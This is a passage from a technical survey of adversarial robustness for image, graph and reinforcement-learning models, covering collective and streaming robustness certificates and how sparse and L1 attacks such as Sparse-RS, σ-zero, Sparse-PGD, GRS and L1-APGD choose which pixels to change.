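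A tight local limit can make the global limit matter less, because an attacker who can change little at each node may never reach the global limit. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019), which covers changes to the edges, reports that on Citeseer, the global limit made more difference when the local limit was looser.

### One change that affects many predictions

Those percentages are based on considering each prediction separately. The attacker can make all 12 changes near one paper, undo them, and make 12 more near the next. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) calls this a single-node attack model, in which the attacker can change the graph anew for each target. An attacker who wants many wrong predictions at once has to make all the changes in one graph.

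Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, count how many predictions can fall together. They begin with an existing certificate for each node n, which gives pₙ, the smallest number of changes for which it no longer guarantees the prediction. Let R(n) be the set of nodes that can influence that prediction, and b_m the number of changes at node m. The attacker's best result is at most the solution of

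maximise Σₙ tₙ, subject to Σ_{m∈R(n)} b_m ≥ pₙtₙ for every n, and Σ_m b_m ≤ B,

where tₙ is 1 if the prediction for node n may change and 0 if it is safe.

One change can count towards flipping several predictions, because the sets R(n) overlap. Suppose the budget is 8 and the four predictions again need at least 3, 4, 4 and 8 changes to flip. If they depend on separate parts of the graph, at most two can flip. If the first three all depend on one node, four changes there may flip all three, but the fourth would need another eight changes elsewhere, so at most three can flip. If all four depend on that node, eight changes there may flip them all, and the collective certificate is no stronger than certifying each prediction separately.

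Whole-number programs of this kind are slow to solve on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables take fractional values. In the case with separate parts, the fractional solution is 2.25, counting two whole predictions and a quarter of another. The number of predictions that flip must be a whole number, so this still proves that the attacker can flip at most two.

On Citeseer, with an attacker who deletes words, the average certifiable radius rose from 7.18 to 351.73, and each collective certificate took 0.29 seconds to compute. With Zügner and Günnemann's method as the starting point and an attacker who adds words, it rose from 17.12 to 971.36. The average weights each budget by the share of nodes that are safe at that budget, so halving the share at every budget would leave the average unchanged. It measures how large a budget the guarantees extend to, but we can infer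 little from it about how many nodes have them. A result on Cora-ML is more informative. At least half of the predictions were safe against up to 6 deleted words with separate certificates, and up to 39 with the collective certificate.

The method can add a local limit even if the original certificates have none. With 1,000 edge deletions allowed on Cora-ML, limiting them to one per node more than doubled the share of safe predictions. If the attacker controls only a fixed number of nodes and has a local limit at each, raising the global budget eventually stops helping the attacker.

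All of this depends on each prediction using only part of the input. If the attacker can add edges, any node can become a neighbour of any other, so we have to assume that every change may affect every prediction. This is why Schuchardt and colleagues get their gains for changed features and deleted edges. Separate images are the easiest case, because changing one never affects the prediction for another.

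### Budgets over time

An attacker who tampers with a camera over many time steps can save larger changes for the steps that matter. A separate cap at each step doesn't allow for this choice. In another experiment by Dvijotham and colleagues, a network repeatedly predicted whether a GitHub repository would reach more than 40 commits within 250 days. The attacker could change the features by up to 3% at every time step. The verifier computed which predictions the attacker could cause at each step, and a dynamic program found the sequence with the most switches between predictions. The program only had to track the previous prediction, but with a shared budget it would also have to track how much of the budget was left.

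Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a budget of this kind. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts and collects rewards, step after step. If δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the limit is

√( Σₜ ‖δₜ‖₂² ) ≤ B.

In the video game Pong, the attacker can leave the picture unchanged until the ball approaches the paddle, then use the budget. The attacker may also respond to everything that has happened so far in the game.

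Over many steps, the way the sizes are combined greatly affects how much each observation can change. With B = 1 and 100 steps, an attacker who spreads the budget evenly can change each observation by 0.1 in L2 if the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared sizes. If the limit applied to the plain sum of the sizes, the figure would be 0.01. If it applied only to the largest change, the attacker could change every observation by 1, and the steps would no longer share a budget.

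The defence adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each observation, much as smoothing does for pictures. If the agent reaches a given reward with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that wins 95% of its games with the noise still wins at least 74% if B = σ, and at least 36% if B = 2σ. Individual actions may change, since the guarantee covers only the final result.

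The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. The proof shows that, for the purpose of the bound, no adaptive attacker does better than one who uses the whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same simplification to bound the average total reward when the limit is on an Lp norm of the whole sequence.

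Longer games are still harder to protect if the attacker's budget grows with their length. An attacker who can change every observation by 0.1σ has a budget of B = σ over 100 steps and B = 2σ over 400, so the guarantee drops from 74% to 36%.

In the experiments by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, a game of Pong ended after one point, which usually took around 100 steps. They estimated the guarantee from 10,000 games with 95% confidence. On Pong and on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the defended agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent actually got under attack. But for full games of Pong, the guarantees weakened as the games got longer.

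### Streams with a limited memory

The guarantee can remain useful over any length of time if the model forgets. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, consider a model that makes each prediction from the last w items in a stream, such as the last few stretches of a sound recording. The attacker may change the items by an average of a, so over t items the shared budget is B = ta. With noise on every item, average accuracy falls by at most

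w ψ(a).

ψ(a) is the largest amount by which a change of size a can shift the probability of any set of noisy items. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and changes measured in L2, ψ(a) = erf(a/(2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function.

The proof has two main steps. First, a change to one item affects at most w predictions, because the item then leaves the window. Second, ψ is concave, meaning that each further unit of change adds no more than the one before, so an attacker maximizes the sum of these effects by spreading the budget evenly. With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and an average change of 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most about 20 percentage points, regardless of the stream's length. With w = 10, the guarantee is almost empty, because the same formula allows a fall of 99 points.

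Real attacks on an undefended model don't have to spread the budget across items, because a small change to an item may have no effect. The attack in the paper lets unused budget build up and changes an item only when there is enough to cause a wrong answer. The experiments covered spoken digits and sensor recordings of people walking, standing or lying down. In both, smaller windows gave stronger guarantees, as the formula implies. Each prediction needs only one noisy run, whereas the ablation certificates for pictures needed thousands of runs.

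### The same change to every input

Some attackers apply the same change to every input. For example, a mark on a camera lens appears in every picture, and an attacker may design a single pattern to fool a classifier on as many pictures as possible. The limit is then ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for the one δ that the attacker adds to every input. The attacker doesn't divide the budget among the pictures, but can't adapt the change to each one.

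Applying one common change to every input is very different from dividing a shared budget among separate changes. Suppose two pictures each have one adjustable feature, and changing it by δ gives the first picture a margin of 1 − 2δ and the second a margin of 1 + 2δ. The first prediction flips if δ is above 0.5 and the second if δ is below −0.5, so no common change can flip both. With separate changes and a shared budget of 1.2, the attacker can flip both by moving the first feature up by 0.6 and the second down by 0.6. But if both margins are 1 − 2δ, a common change of 0.6 flips both predictions. The same change would flip a hundred predictions with that margin, while separate changes would need a shared budget above 50.

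In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out that separate proofs can never succeed on pairs like the first one, because each picture has its own adversarial example. Their verifier, RACoon, combines the linear bounds for several pictures. In the example, the average of the two margins is 1 for every δ, so the margins can't both be negative. For a neural network, RACoon adjusts the weights of such an average together with the slopes of the linear bounds on ReLU, to make the average's minimum as high as possible. Verifiers that choose the slopes for each picture separately may miss the best combination. One application Banerjee and Singh name is similar to the two-digit task, with the same distortion affecting every digit of a number.

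### An average over all possible inputs

A budget can also limit the average change over a whole data distribution, letting the attacker choose how much to change each possible picture. Kumar and colleagues contrast their work on streams with earlier guarantees of this type, in which the inputs are independent and changing one does not affect the prediction for another.

Limiting the average change to a over a fixed test set of n pictures is the same as sharing a total budget of na among them. When pictures are drawn from a distribution, a limit on the average doesn't restrict the change to any particular picture. For example, an average of 0.1 allows the attacker to change 10% of the pictures by 1 each and leave the rest alone. A guarantee can therefore only cover average accuracy, because nobody can tell whether the next picture will be one the attacker has chosen. If a classifier is correct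 on 80% of pictures and provably withstands every change smaller than 1 on them, an attacker limited to an average of 0.1 can change at most 10% of all pictures by 1 or more, so accuracy stays at 70% or above.

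## How do attacks choose which pixels to change?

Proofs and certificates give a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The upper bound is close to the true value only if the attack searches well, which is hard when the number of changed pixels is limited. An attacker with an L∞ limit decides only how far to move each feature, but an attacker who may change k pixels has to choose both the pixels and their new colours. These choices depend on each other, since a pixel that has no effect when turned white may change the prediction when turned blue.

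Trying every combination of pixels and colours is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels, and each set can take about 10¹⁸ combinations of colours even if we allow only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. Most attacks therefore use the network's gradient to guide their search.

### Why a gradient step goes wrong

The gradient of the margin gives the rate at which the margin changes for a small change in each feature. One backward pass through the network computes the rates for all features. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for norm balls, moves every feature a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, returns to the nearest point of the ball if it has left it, and repeats. This works well because the gradient hardly changes over a small step.

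An attacker with a count limit changes a few pixels by a large amount, and the gradient can wrongly predict the effect of such large changes. Suppose that raising one black pixel by v changes the margin by −v + 1.5v². The gradient at v = 0 is −1, so for a step of 8/255 it predicts a drop of 0.031, close to the true drop of 0.030. For the full change from black (0) to white (1), it predicts a drop of 1, but the margin rises by 0.5.

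*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a general bound on this error. Let λ be the fastest rate at which the gradient at one pixel can change as that pixel's colour changes, and C the number of colour values per pixel. The prediction for a full change of the pixel can be wrong by up to λC/2. In the example, λ is 3 and C is 1, so the error of 1.5 equals the bound. If each colour value moves by only 8/255, the predicted drop is about 32 times smaller but the bound on the error is about a thousand times smaller, so the prediction is much more reliable for small steps.

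The paper also measured the gradient's error on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks, by stopping an attack partway and comparing the predicted effect of changing each further pixel with the true effect. On nine public CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. For two of the ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing each of the 50 or so pixels it ranked highest would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

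The gradient was a better guide to colour. Its signs select one of the eight extreme colours for each pixel. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, that colour was the best of the eight in 26 to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

### From saliency to random search

The first attacks of this kind grew or shrank a set of pixels to change. JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, starts with an unchanged picture and adds pixels greedily. According to Carlini and Wagner, it uses gradients to estimate how much changing each pair of pixels would raise the target class's score and lower the other scores, then changes the pair with the largest product of the two effects. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet because each picture has about 69 billion pairs of colour values to compare at every step.

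Their own attack works in the opposite direction, starting with an L2 attack that can change every pixel. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at the adversarial example to estimate how much the pixel contributes, then permanently restores the original value of the pixel that contributes least. The L2 attack runs again on the remaining pixels, and the process repeats until the L2 attack fails. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it led to 1.5 times as many changes. For randomly chosen target classes, the attack needed an average of 16 changes on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 and 58 for the better of two versions of JSMA.

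The one-pixel attack uses evolutionary search instead of gradients. It keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them to make new ones, and retains the more effective ones. SparseFool, from 2019, treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the picture. The fewest changes needed to cross a flat boundary are easy to find because the features' contributions add up. Zhong and Liu point out that SparseFool doesn't strictly limit the number of changed pixels, and that cutting its result down to k pixels makes the attack much weaker.

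PGD0, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same year, adapts projected gradient descent to a fixed k. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the whole picture, then projects the result onto the set of pictures with at most k changed pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls the naive use of PGD under a count limit sub-optimal. This method can get stuck, for example, when the attacker may change only one pixel and has already moved pixel A by 1. Pixel B would do more damage, but the next gradient step moves B by only 0.1. The projection keeps the larger change, to A, and undoes the change to B. The same thing happens at each later step, so B never stays changed.

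Sparse-RS, a random search from 2022, avoids this problem because it tries full changes. It starts with k random pixels. At each step it swaps some of them for other random ones, gives each new pixel a random extreme colour, and runs the network. It keeps the new set if the loss improves and otherwise returns to the old one. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. The attack needs only the network's outputs, so a black-box attacker can use it too.

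Random swaps work surprisingly well because the attack keeps only those that improve its set of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified CIFAR-10 example in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attacker who may change 20 pixels needs ten of them to be helpful. Random single swaps succeed after about 300 steps if the attack keeps only improvements, whereas an attack that moves randomly from one set to the next, whether or not the new set is better, would need around 70 million.

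### Looking for the smallest count: σ-zero

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest number of changes that fools the network, while PGD0 and Sparse-RS take k as given. One run of a minimum-count attack per picture gives results for every k, because we can count how many of its examples use at most 5, 10 or 20 changes. A fixed-k attack needs a separate run for each k, but it can use the whole run to search sets of the allowed size. A minimum-count attack that starts with 200 changes and gets down to 23 has failed at k = 20, even though it may have taken few of its steps near that size.

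σ-zero is a minimum-count attack that uses gradients. The count itself has no useful gradient, since it stays the same when a change grows from 0.1 to 0.9 and jumps when the change reaches zero. Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation,

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

| Change to a feature | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the smooth count | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

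The smooth count gives each large change a value close to 1 and each tiny change a value close to 0. The faint haze over the ship, which changes all 3,072 features by 8/255, has a smooth count of about 1,524.

σ-zero minimises the smooth count divided by the number of features, plus a loss. The loss is zero if the network gives a wrong answer, and the margin plus 1 if the answer is right. Because the first term is always below 1, every adversarial example has a lower total than every correctly classified picture. The search therefore alternates between mostly lowering the margin while the network is right and lowering only the count while it is wrong. Carlini and Wagner's attacks have to search, for each picture, for a suitable weight between fooling the network and keeping the change small, which σ-zero avoids.

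A smooth count alone would leave thousands of tiny changes, because each adds little to the count. So after each gradient step, σ-zero resets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3 and adapts to the picture. Suppose four features have changed by 0.9, 0.4, 0.28 and 0.05. The attack resets the last two and checks the network's output. If the network still misclassifies the picture, τ rises to about 0.31, so the next reset can remove slightly larger changes. If it doesn't, τ falls to about 0.29. The gradient steps and the adjustments to τ get smaller over the run, and the attack returns the adversarial example with the fewest changes it has found.

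Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full version needed to change a median of 32 of an image's 3,072 values. Without the resetting step, the median was above 3,000. Adjusting τ was only a refinement, but it also made the attack less sensitive to its settings.

Among minimum-count attacks, the one that performed closest to σ-zero started from a picture that the network already misclassified and worked back towards the original. On one ImageNet network, it changed a median of 14 values and took 205 seconds per picture, while σ-zero changed 13 values and took 2.8 seconds. In the earlier comparison with fixed-k attacks, σ-zero ran for at most 1,000 steps and stopped as soon as it reached the permitted number of changes.

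### Separating the pixels from their colours: Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD keeps k fixed and stores the choice of pixels separately from their colour changes. The list p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, and the mask m holds a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 for the rest. The change to pixel i is mᵢpᵢ, and each step of the attack updates both p and m.

Updating the colours is the easy part because they only have to stay within the valid range, which is a box. Zhong and Liu therefore use the same rule as for an L∞ ball, moving each value by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

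The mask is harder to update because its entries are zeros and ones, which can't change gradually. The attack therefore keeps a continuous score for every pixel and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. To update a score, it multiplies the gradient at that pixel by the proposed colour change, which estimates how much changing the pixel would increase the network's loss. Many updates leave the selection unchanged, because it changes only when an unselected pixel's score overtakes a selected one's. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores to start from a different set of pixels.

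The colour update has two versions. The projected version changes the proposed colours of only the k selected pixels, which refines the current attack. The unprojected version changes the proposed colours of all pixels, so that a pixel selected later already has a promising colour. Zhong and Liu found that each version succeeds on some pictures where the other fails.

Sparse-PGD far outperformed Sparse-RS on most networks when both had fewer than 1,000 steps. This makes it practical for training, where the attack has to run on every batch of pictures and gets only 20 steps. It can also produce patches. The mask then records the positions of patches instead of single pixels, and each selected position marks a whole square, row or other shape to change.

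Sparse-PGD's weakness is the estimate it uses to score pixels. For a pixel outside the current set, it treats the slope at the original colour as constant over the whole proposed change, the same extrapolation that failed in the black pixel example. The attack then moves to the new candidate without checking whether it is better than the old one.

### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead attacks to them. An early case was defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked by making the scores so large that the gradients of the final output rounded to zero. Their attacks used the scores directly and succeeded on every picture. Distillation raised the average number of changes they needed under the count measure only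 from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

When the number of changed pixels is limited, networks often appear more robust than they are because the attack fails. Zhong and Liu tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with Croce and Hein's method to resist PGD0. With up to 20 pixels changed, the network correctly classified 61.1% of test images under PGD0, 27.3% under the projected version of Sparse-PGD, and only 4.9% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, so nearly all of its apparent robustness to PGD0 came from that attack missing changes that would have fooled the network.

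For this reason, Zhong and Liu combine three attacks into an ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 steps each. A picture counts as broken once one attack succeeds, and the later attacks skip it. On a network trained with Sparse-PGD, the ensemble took 148 minutes for 1,000 pictures, while PGD0 alone took 750 minutes.

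Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking under count limits to the shape of the permitted set. The set isn't convex, so projecting back onto it often moves the attack in a very different direction from the gradient. The shape can't be the full explanation, because the amount of masking also depends on what the network has learned. On their network trained with Sparse-PGD against scattered pixels, Sparse-RS left 61.8% of the pictures correctly classified and the better version of Sparse-PGD left 81.7%. When the attacker could instead repaint one 5-by-5 patch, Sparse-PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 26.7% compared with 56.4% for Sparse-RS. The network's gradients were therefore misleading for the kind of attack it had trained against but still useful for patch attacks.

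### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a 2026 preprint, attributes the same failures to how attacks accept changes. It treats every attack of this kind as a search that repeatedly suggests a new set of coloured pixels and then accepts or rejects it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to make suggestions but accepts all of them. Sparse-RS rejects bad suggestions but makes them without using the gradient. The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to make suggestions and rejects the bad ones.

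GRS starts like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels in random colours. It then repeats these steps:

1. For every pixel outside the set, it finds the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient favour and estimates how much that change would lower the margin.
2. For every pixel in the set, it estimates how much the existing change contributes.
3. It draws some pixels to add and the same number to drop, with a preference for promising additions and for changes that contribute little.
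4. It runs the network on the new picture and keeps the swap only if the true margin has fallen.

Step 1 estimates the pixel's contribution as if the score were linear, using the gradient as the weights. If evaluating the network then shows that the margin has risen, GRS discards the swap, and the bad prediction has wasted one step.

The draw should favour the top estimates to a degree that depends on how reliable the estimates are. GRS rescales the estimates to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws each pixel with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the rescaled estimate and T is the temperature. For additions T is 4, so a pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with an average estimate. For removals T is 1, so a pixel with z = 4 is 55 times as likely.

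On the four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for pixels already changed and 0.06 to 0.12 for the others. This makes sense because the gradient at the current picture already reflects the changes made so far, while the effect of changing a new pixel is still a guess.

The gradient stays the same between accepted swaps, so GRS would keep drawing the pixels it ranks highest. To prevent this, GRS excludes each pixel it tries until a swap is accepted or too few pixels are left to draw from. With k = 20, it swaps 16 pixels at a time at the start and one at a time by the end.

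### The 2026 comparison

The paper compares GRS with Sparse-AutoAttack on 18 main settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, with 10,000 steps per attack. The table gives robust accuracy under each attack for six of these settings, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better of the two versions. The last column is for a variant of GRS that accepts every suggestion.

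| Network | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | GRS, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 20 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 87.2% |
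| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 43.7% |

GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble on eight of the 18 settings and significantly weaker on one, the CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks in the third row. On the other nine, the difference could be due to chance. The significance test uses only pictures that one attack breaks and the other doesn't. With 18 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one false positive, so chance is very unlikely to explain eight wins.

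GRS also needs less computation than the ensemble. The paper counts a forward pass through the network as one unit and a backward pass as two, so a step of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes 3 units and a step of Sparse-RS takes 1. When both run for the same number of steps, GRS takes 3 units per step and the ensemble takes up to 7. Cinà and colleagues count a backward pass as one unit, which would change these figures to 2 and up to 5, so GRS needs less computation under either convention.

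The gap is larger in measured time. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds and the three members of the ensemble took 527 to 699. However, this test ran every member on every picture, while the real ensemble skips pictures that an earlier member has already attacked successfully. Part of the gap comes from the official code for Sparse-RS, which took longer than Sparse-PGD even though each of its steps needs a third of the computation. Comparing the amount of computation is therefore fairer than comparing times.

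Other attacks fell further behind on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, σ-zero matched GRS on two of the five networks, despite the mismatch in units. PGD0 failed on 27 to 55% of the ImageNet pictures, while GRS failed on 3 to 26%.

### Which part of the attack does the work

The last column of the table accounts for most of the difference between the attacks. If GRS accepts every suggestion, as Sparse-PGD does, it fails on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the pictures, a much larger effect than that of any other part of the method.

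Further tests used an earlier version of GRS on five CIFAR-10 settings, where it performs as well as the later one. When new pixels got random colours instead of those the gradient favours, the attack failed on 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more of the pictures. Choosing pixels at random instead of by their estimated effects made a difference of 0.5 to 1.3 points, which could have been chance on two of the five settings. So on CIFAR-10 the gradient helps a little more with choosing colours than with choosing pixels, and checking each swap on the network matters far more than either.

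Attacks must choose pixels more carefully on ImageNet, where each picture has about 50,000. In tests on two networks, when the attack followed the gradient's ranking as closely for new pixels as for old ones, the share of pictures it failed to break rose from 7.4% to 13.0% on one network and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other. The search kept returning to a few pixels that had large gradients but little effect when changed.

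On the CIFAR-10 network trained with Sparse-PGD, the gradient scored poorly on every measure of reliability, and the rankings were slightly worse than random. GRS still left fewer pictures unbroken than Sparse-RS, by 3.4 points, and it was weaker when it didn't use the gradient. The paper doesn't explain this result, so its measurements of single changes don't fully account for how the attack behaves over thousands of steps.

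The paper also lists some limits. The bound of λC/2 applies to a single change, and nobody estimated λ for these networks. ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bound is a possible explanation for the measurements but can't predict them. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the ensemble was significantly stronger than GRS with 100 changed pixels, and also with 50 in one of three runs. The final settings came from comparing nine variants on two ImageNet networks, but the comparison used separate images from the main test, and the gains were similar on other networks. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS for an attacker who sees only outputs.

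The comparison also comes from the designers of the winning attack, in a new preprint whose code and detailed results are not yet available. They ran most rivals from official code with the original evaluation settings, which makes the comparison more credible, but other groups need to repeat it. None of the tested networks were trained against GRS, but later ones may be, as earlier ones were against PGD0 and Sparse-PGD.

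### What one failed attack tells an evaluator

A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness when the same attack often misses adversarial examples that other attacks find, and on some networks it misses most of them.

Agreement between several failed attacks can be just as misleading. On the network trained with Sparse-PGD, both versions of Sparse-PGD, σ-zero, PGD0 and a greedy attack called GreedyPixel left between 80.5% and 85.8% of the pictures unbroken. All five attacks relied on the same misleading gradients, so their similar results did not confirm one another. Sparse-RS and GRS lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy to the 56.3% mentioned earlier, at least 24 points below the result of any of the five.

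An evaluator should therefore combine attacks that fail for different reasons. At least one should not use gradients, and at least one should test each change on the network before accepting it. GRS is a good first choice on present evidence because it finds most of what the ensemble finds with less than half the computation, but the ensemble still succeeds on some pictures where GRS fails. On the ImageNet network XCiT, GRS left 26.4% of the pictures correctly classified and the ensemble left 28.4%, while the two together left 23.4%.

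Repeating a random attack also helps. On one CIFAR-10 network, the earlier version of GRS left 4.3% of the pictures unbroken after one run and 3.3% after two runs with different random choices. If a second or longer run still breaks many new pictures, the upper bound on robust accuracy is still falling, and the evaluator should keep running the attack.

If an image survives the attacks and no complete verifier can determine whether it is robust, we can say only that nobody has broken it yet, and report the attacks used, the number of steps and the value of k.

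## How do attacks spend a total budget?

An attacker with a total budget B can increase changes gradually, instead of deciding whether each pixel may change at all, as a count limit requires. The permitted set is also convex, which suits projected gradient descent. But the attacker still has to divide B among thousands of features, and following the direction of steepest ascent works badly in practice.

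### Why the steepest step moves one feature

For a small change δ, the network's loss rises by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at feature i, so the steepest steps are the worst-case changes for a linear score whose weights are the gradient. An L∞ step moves every feature by the full ε, an L2 step follows the gradient, and an L1 step uses the whole budget where |gᵢ| is largest, because the same amount of change elsewhere would raise the loss less. For two features with gradient (5, 3) and a limit of 1, the steps are as follows.

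| Limit | Steepest step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, 1) | 8 |
| L2 | (0.86, 0.51) | 5.83 |
| L1 | (1, 0) | 5 |

The steepest step in an L1 attack changes only one feature, so 100 such steps would change at most 100 of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 picture. SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, therefore moves the 1% of features with the largest gradients, about 31 features, by equal amounts at each step.

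The valid pixel range gives a better reason to move several features. Suppose the two features start at (0.9, 0.5), neither may exceed 1, and B = 1. The steepest L1 step takes the first feature to 1.9. Clipping brings it back to 1, so the attacker has used only 0.1 of the budget and gained 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An attacker who respects both limits together raises the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, and gains 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0. This greedy filling is optimal for a linear score.

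### EAD: a penalty instead of a budget

An early L1 attack had no fixed budget. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, minimised

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

where f falls as the network comes to favour the attacker's target class, and c and β are weights. The mixture of L1 and L2 penalties is called an elastic net. With β = 0, the formula is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

Each step of EAD follows the gradient of the other two terms, then shrinks the result. Changes no larger than β go back to zero, and larger ones move closer to zero by β. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.300 and 0.006 become 0.290 and 0. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered EAD's average total change from 22.6 to 13.6. This reduction depends on the shrinking step. When Chen and colleagues added the same penalty to Carlini and Wagner's optimiser, which has no such step, the total stayed at about 22.

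On CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen target classes, EAD needed an average total change of 6.1 when it kept the successful example with the smallest total. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed 13.6, and a simple iterated gradient attack under an L1 limit needed 17.5. All three succeeded on every picture. EAD's changes were more concentrated: the largest change in a picture averaged 0.17, compared with 0.04 for the L2 attack. EAD was slow because it searched for a suitable c in nine rounds of 1,000 steps.

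### L1-APGD, step by step

Croce and Hein returned to a fixed budget with L1-APGD, the attack they introduced in *Mind the Box*. After each gradient step, it moves to the nearest picture that satisfies both the budget and the valid pixel range. To find that picture, it shrinks every change by the same amount λ, sets changes smaller than λ to zero, and clips the rest to the valid range. It picks λ so that the sizes of the resulting changes add up to the budget B, or sets λ to zero if clipping alone meets the budget. EAD shrinks changes in the same way, but by an amount fixed in advance.

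Earlier attacks projected onto the L1 ball first and clipped afterwards. For the same two features at (0.9, 0.5), with B = 1 and proposed changes of 1.0 and 0.4, the changes total 1.4, so the ball projection subtracts 0.2 from each. This leaves 0.8 and 0.2, and clipping then reduces the first to 0.1. But the first feature can change by at most 0.1, so the proposed changes would have fit the budget after clipping alone. The exact projection therefore keeps changes of 0.1 and 0.4. Croce and Hein prove that the older method never uses more of the budget than the exact one and often uses less, so it cannot reach part of the permitted set. The exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute.

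L1-APGD also adapts the number of features it moves. With B = 12 on CIFAR-10, the first step moves a fifth of the features, or 614, by about 0.02 each. In a run of 100 steps, the attack updates this number every four steps. It counts the features in which the highest-loss image so far differs from the original, then divides by 1.5. If the count is 300, the next steps move the 200 features with the largest gradients. The attack therefore searches widely at first and refines a few features later. Near the end, the steps move roughly 2B features, about as many as the greedy solution for a linear score would change.

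The step size also depends on the number of features to move. While this number keeps falling by more than 5% between reviews, the total movement per step stays at B, and the attack restarts from its best picture. Once it no longer falls that much, the attack divides the movement by 1.5 at each review, down to a minimum of B/10.

A stronger version uses a budget of 3B for the first 30% of its steps, 2B for the next 30% and B for the rest, projecting onto the smaller set each time the budget drops. The most damaging pictures tend to lie on thin edges of the permitted set, where most features are unchanged or at a limit, and a gradient search reaches those edges slowly. In a larger set, the same pictures lie in the interior, where the search can approach them from more directions.

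### Results against earlier attacks

Croce and Hein tested this version on 12 CIFAR-10 networks with B = 12, using 1,000 images. The table gives robust accuracy after 100 steps, or 900 for EAD. The B&B attack starts from an image of another class and works back towards the original.

| Network trained against | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | B&B | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks | 87.1% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
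| L2 attacks | 91.5% | 40.3% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 30.2% |
| L∞ attacks | 88.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

L1-APGD was the strongest attack on 11 of the 12 networks, but it and B&B performed almost equally in longer runs with restarts. In those runs, the network trained against L2 attacks kept 27.0% accuracy under L1-APGD and 27.5% under B&B, while B&B was slightly stronger on the network trained against L1 attacks. L1-APGD's main advantage is therefore that it finds good perturbations quickly.

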